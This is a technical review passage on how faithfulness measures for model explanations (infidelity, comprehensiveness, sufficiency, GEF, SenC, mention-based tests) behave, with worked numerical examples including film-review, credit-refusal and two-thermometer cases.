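The scores here are contributions, so the tester adds them without multiplying by the perturbation. The table mixes subset sizes because two features with subsets of size one give only two data points, and any correlation between two points is 1, −1 or undefined.

Correlation does not depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling the Shapley values multiplies their infidelity by 42 but leaves their correlation at 0.993. This makes correlation useful for comparing methods that report scores in different units, but not for predicting how much the output will fall.

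The attribution in the fourth row of the table, (2, 1), has a perfect correlation although all its predictions are wrong. It underestimates every fall in the output by exactly 1, and a constant error doesn't affect correlation. Its infidelity is three times the gradient's.

When the subset size is fixed, the test also can't detect a constant added to every score, because this changes every predicted fall by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. Multiplying all the scores by 0.1 and adding 0.9, which made explanations look stable earlier, doesn't change the correlation either. A tester who combines this test with a stability measure could therefore rate nearly constant explanations highly on both. If an explanation is completely constant, however, the correlation is undefined because all the predicted falls are equal.

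Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that sampling subsets may give an inaccurate estimate. With 20 features there are 184,756 subsets of size ten, and a tester might sample a hundred of them. They also list several baselines, including the mean of the training data, an input for which the output is close to zero, and values from a generative model. The same explanation can get a different correlation with each baseline.

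### Whether one explanation can be best on every test

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to avoid these choices. They write ten faithfulness measures in a common notation and prove that a single attribution would be optimal on all ten. They then train a network to produce such attributions and report the highest overall faithfulness on 12 tasks with images, text and tables.

However, the theorem assumes that some attribution maximises the correlation for every possible collection of subsets, and the two-feature function has no such attribution. If the tester removes x₁ alone, x₂ alone and both together, the correlation is perfect only when the scores are in the ratio 2 to 1. If the tester removes nothing, x₁ alone and x₂ alone, the falls are 0, 3 and 2, and the ratio must be 3 to 2. Guo and colleagues also replace infidelity's squared error with a correlation, which removes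 the difference that separates (2, 1) from the gradient.

They trained the network to maximise a correlation of this kind and chose its training examples by scoring explanations on all ten measures, which makes their experimental result less surprising. A high score on those measures shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations would do well on a measure not used in training.

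In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that there is no single correct measure to find. They call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, each prefers the explanation that the other rejects. They prove this for infidelity and two criteria for rationales, which are sets of features singled out as important:

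- Comprehensiveness is the fall in output when the tester deletes the rationale. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in output when the tester keeps only the rationale. Lower is better.

Suppose a model rates how negative a film review is. It starts from 0.1, adds 0.5 if the review contains "awful", "terrible" or both, and adds 0.3 if it contains "boring". A review with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation of this score names "awful" and another names "boring".

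| Rationale | Output with only this word | Sufficiency | Output without this word | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "awful" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| "boring" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Awful" is the better explanation by sufficiency, but "boring" is better by comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct. "Awful" supports the score more on its own, but deleting it doesn't change the score because "terrible" has the same effect.

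Shanklin and colleagues break each criterion into three parts: the inputs to compare, the model response that supports the explanation, and the rule for combining the results. They rewrite eight criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The criteria all use the model's outputs to judge explanations, but they rely on different interpretations of what an explanation means. A list of words can be read to mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to produce it. An attribution can be read as predicting the size of output changes or only as ranking the features.

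They conclude that the word "faithfulness" doesn't specify what is being claimed about an explanation, so the explanation's intended use has to determine the claim. This explains the film review well, but it doesn't make every disagreement legitimate, since two criteria can also differ because one uses too few samples or a badly chosen baseline. Shanklin and colleagues allow that differences in some choices, such as the reference values for removed features, can reflect either a legitimate difference in the claim being tested or a flaw in the method.

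### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues apply the argument to credit refusals. US law requires lenders to tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values that compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. The notice to the applicant lists the factors with the largest contributions.

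The legal setting helps determine the reference profile. In the notice, the lender explains why it refused the application rather than approving it, and one method in the official guidance compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval boundary. The bank's procedure permits this, but its worked example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

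The setting does not determine how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. Shapley values give the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

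The bank's choice would also fail a comprehensiveness test, because correcting late payments and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5, while correcting credit history and late payments lowers them by 7. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. The tester has to decide whether the notice should divide responsibility for the score or point to the most useful corrections, and collecting more data won't resolve that choice.

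### Recomputing the explanation each time

All eight of those criteria judge one fixed explanation. A co-movement test instead recomputes the explanation after every perturbation. Suppose five perturbations have these effects:

| Perturbation | Output change | Rank | Explanation change | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |
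| D | 0.7 | 4 | 0.28 | 3 |
| E | 0.9 | 5 | 0.60 | 5 |

Only C and D are out of order, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.9 or higher. An unrelated explanation therefore has about a 4% chance of reaching 0.9, so a real test needs many more than five perturbations.

*Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach into a criterion called Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF). GEF centres on how well an explanation aligns with its model and requires no threshold. It is meant to combine existing perturbation-based evaluations so that testers no longer need a separate one for each task.

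They object mainly that current practice ignores the geometry the model has learned and the non-linear mappings in both the model and the explanation. GEF therefore draws on differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. Distance along a curve can differ from straight-line distance. For example, the ends of a half-circle of radius 1 are 2 apart in a straight line but 3.14 apart along the arc. The University of Potsdam's *Explaining4.0*, a report on the research project behind GEF, describes the purpose as correcting simplifying assumptions, such as that a model responds linearly or that a perturbation has a constant effect. The project also produced a faster version, Fast-GEF.

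Hedström and colleagues benchmarked GEF on language, vision and tabular tasks. They tested explanation methods ranging from local linear approximations to feature visualisations, sparse autoencoders and language models that explain another model's predictions. GEF can cover this range because it compares changes in explanations, and a tester can measure the distance between two explanations even when they are paragraphs of text. Infidelity needs a score for every feature, which a written explanation does not provide.

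### Two explanations that mislead a co-movement test

Consider an explanation that multiplies the model's output by a fixed list of numbers v:

Φ(x; θ) = f(x; θ) × v

Its change is always the output change times the length of v:

‖Φ(x'; θ') − Φ(x; θ)‖ = |f(x'; θ') − f(x; θ)| × ‖v‖

The correlation is therefore exactly 1 for every model and every set of perturbations that changes the output, whether the tester perturbs the input or the parameters. Yet the explanation contains no information about the features, because their relative scores come from v, which is fixed in advance. It also passes most parameter randomisation tests that compare the sizes of scores, because randomising a model changes its output.

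The correlation can also fail to credit a correct explanation. The gradient of a linear model f(x) = w·x is w for every input, so the explanation never changes and the correlation is undefined. Software that replaces undefined values with 0 would give the gradient the same score as a random attribution. But the gradient's infidelity is 0 for any perturbation I, because I·w equals the fall in output.

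The first construction also scores poorly on infidelity. With v = (0.6, 0.8), it explains the earlier two-feature function at (1, 1) as (2.4, 3.2). This explanation ranks the features in the wrong order, and its infidelity is 1.45, more than four times the gradient's.

Curved distances would not by themselves solve either problem. Two identical explanations are at distance zero in any geometry, so the linear model's gradient still shows no change. If the tester measures lengths along a path of small perturbations, each step in the output times v is still ‖v‖ times as long as the step in the output. A criterion needs another safeguard, such as a check on which features the scores belong to. Anyone using GEF or a similar criterion can include both constructions as controls and see how it ranks them.

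Parameter perturbations help with the linear model, since changing the weights from w to w + u changes the gradient by a distance of ‖u‖. They don't help when the explanation is the output times v. Using contributions instead of gradients also makes the linear model's explanation change with the input, but this change doesn't always match the change in the output. If w is (1, 1) and the input changes by (1, −1), the contributions change by 1 and −1. Both contributions are correct, but their changes cancel, so the output stays the same.

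Differences in perturbation size can also produce a high correlation between explanation changes and output changes. If an explanation returned the input as its scores, larger perturbations would change it more, and they would also change most models' outputs more. Keeping all perturbations the same size removes this source of correlation.

### A test of which features move the explanation

Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, adds information about individual features to the comparison. The method, SenC, splits an image into segments and hides random combinations of them. It works as follows:

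1. For each masked image, compute the change in confidence and the Spearman correlation between the new explanation and the original one.
2. For each segment, add up 1 minus the confidence change over all the masked images that kept the segment. A high total means that the prediction tends to survive when the segment does.
3. Do the same with the explanation correlations.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists of totals.

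A high result means that the segments that preserve the prediction also preserve the explanation. Tan tested 1,000 images per dataset, with 5,000 masks per image. As a control, Tan included random explanations, whose results should average about zero.

On MNIST digits, every method except GradCAM averaged above 0.6. On CIFAR-10 photographs, DeepLIFT had the highest average at 0.351, GradCAM scored 0.052, and layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 to −0.012, no better than random. Tan attributes the decline to more complex data and models. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the model, because the digits went through a four-layer network and the photographs through ResNet-18.

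A second version masks groups of weights, layer by layer, to find those that matter to both the prediction and the explanation. Average scores were much lower. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients reached 0.32 and GradCAM 0.14. Fully connected layers scored far below convolutional ones, and Tan suspects that masking any part of a fully connected layer damages the rest.

SenC rejects an explanation equal to the output times v, provided the output stays positive. Multiplying v by a positive number never changes the order of its scores, so the correlation with the original explanation is always 1, and the totals in step 3 only count how often each segment was kept, which is random. But SenC also rejects the exact gradient of a linear model, because its correlation is constant too. An explanation that gradually reshuffled a fixed list of scores as the confidence changed would pass, because its correlations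 would follow the prediction closely, even though the order of the scores would be arbitrary.

Tan also asked 21 people to rate explanations of ImageNet predictions. Integrated Gradients and GradCAM did well both in these ratings and on SenC. This is weak support for SenC, because it involves so few methods and because people may prefer a map for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Mentions of an inserted word

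Written explanations let a test link the output change more directly to the feature. Siegel and colleagues insert words into a text and have a language model answer and explain again. They measure the shift in the output probabilities by total variation distance and correlate it with whether the explanation mentions the inserted words. A faithful explanation should mention the words that changed the prediction and omit those that did not.

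Suppose four insertions shift the probabilities by 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the explanations mention only the two most influential words, the correlation is 0.82. If they mention only the most influential one, it rises to 0.94. If they repeat the whole input every time, the correlation is undefined because the mentions never vary. This improves on a test that penalises only omissions, which would reward copying the input.

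Nothing here corresponds to the output times v. Changing the explanation's text completely whenever the prediction changes doesn't help unless the text also names the word responsible. The explanation also doesn't have to be stable, so its wording can vary freely.

The example also shows that the score depends on the length of the explanation. Mentioning the word that shifted the prediction by 0.3 seems reasonable, but it lowers the correlation because each word is counted only as mentioned or not, regardless of how much it influenced the prediction. Two models with equally faithful explanations could therefore score differently because one writes longer explanations. Comparing explanations of similar length would reduce this problem.

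An explanation can also mention the inserted word without claiming that it influenced the answer. For example, "The joyous horses are outside" contains the inserted word "joyous" but gives it no role in the answer. Matching exact words would still count this sentence, and would miss "the happy horses", which expresses the same idea with a different word.

### Inputs that never occur

Every test in this section runs the model on altered inputs, many of which would never occur in practice. Blanking out 15 patches of a photograph, for example, produces an image unlike anything in the training data. The strangeness of that image may itself reduce accuracy, which complicates the usual reasoning behind removal tests. As *F-Fidelity* (2024) explains, these tests treat a larger drop in accuracy after the highlighted parts are removed as confirmation that those parts were important.

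An example with two thermometers that always agree shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model takes their readings, x₁ and x₂, and returns f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)². On real data the second term is always zero, so the output is the temperature. At (20, 20) the gradient is (1, 0). The table shows what happens when the tester sets readings to 0.

| Readings after the change | Output | Fall predicted by the gradient | Actual fall |
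| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 20) | 400 | 20 | −380 |
| (20, 0) | 420 | 0 | −400 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The gradient predicts the output change exactly for the only realistic perturbation and is off by 400 for the other two. Averaged over all three, its infidelity is over 100,000. The errors come entirely from perturbations that make the thermometer readings disagree, which never happens in the data, but a tester might blame the explanation method. The errors still reflect how the model behaves, but they matter only if a thermometer might fail.

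Several remedies are available, each with a drawback. Filling in realistic values, as conditional removal does, keeps the readings consistent but requires a good model of the data. Yeh and colleagues remove square patches of an image instead of scattered pixels. They argue that removing scattered pixels tests little, because the surrounding pixels still contain almost all the information. Square patches remove more information, but the resulting image is hardly more realistic than one with scattered pixels missing.

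A tester can also remove the highlighted features from every training example, train a new model on the altered data and measure how much accuracy falls. The new model was trained on such inputs, so its accuracy does not fall merely because they are unfamiliar. Tan notes that retraining raises doubts about whether the result still concerns the original model. In the thermometer example, if the original model uses only the first reading, a model retrained without it will use the second and be just as accurate. The test would then classify the first reading as unimportant, even though the original model relied on it.

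An easier precaution is to remove the same number of features at random and compare the falls in output. If random removal lowers the output as much, the test cannot distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. The inputs are still unrealistic, so an explanation can outperform random removal merely because it selects the features whose removal makes the input most unlike the training data.

Tan names unrealistic masks as a threat to the reliability of SenC. They affect SenC twice, because both the prediction and the new explanation are computed from the masked image. A gradient at an unnatural input may be exact and still be irrelevant to how the model treats the original. Masking weights creates a similar difficulty, because the network was not trained with those weights missing.

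### Testing on real inputs only

In 2025 Rawal and colleagues argued for evaluating explanations without perturbation. One way is to check whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to identify inputs that the model treats alike. The tester finds real records with similar values on those features and compares the model's predictions for them with its prediction for the original input.

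Suppose a model approves a loan, and we have two explanations for the decision, one based on the applicant's income and the other on the applicant's age. The model approves 19 of the 20 past applicants with the closest incomes, but only 12 of the 20 closest in age. If it approves 60% of all applicants, we would expect 12 approvals by chance, so income is the better explanation. This comparison uses only real applicants and the model's existing predictions.

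The method cannot distinguish between features that always occur together. Records with similar readings on the first thermometer also have similar readings on the second, so an explanation that names the wrong thermometer does just as well as one that names the right one. If postcode closely matches income, an explanation that names postcode would also pass, even if the model never used postcode.

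It also tests less of the explanation, because the comparison uses the top-ranked features but not the sizes or signs of their scores. An explanation that presents a high income as a reason for refusal would pass. The comparison needs enough similar records, too. Few past applicants will match on eight features at once, and an unusual applicant, whose refusal may most need explaining, will have the fewest matches.
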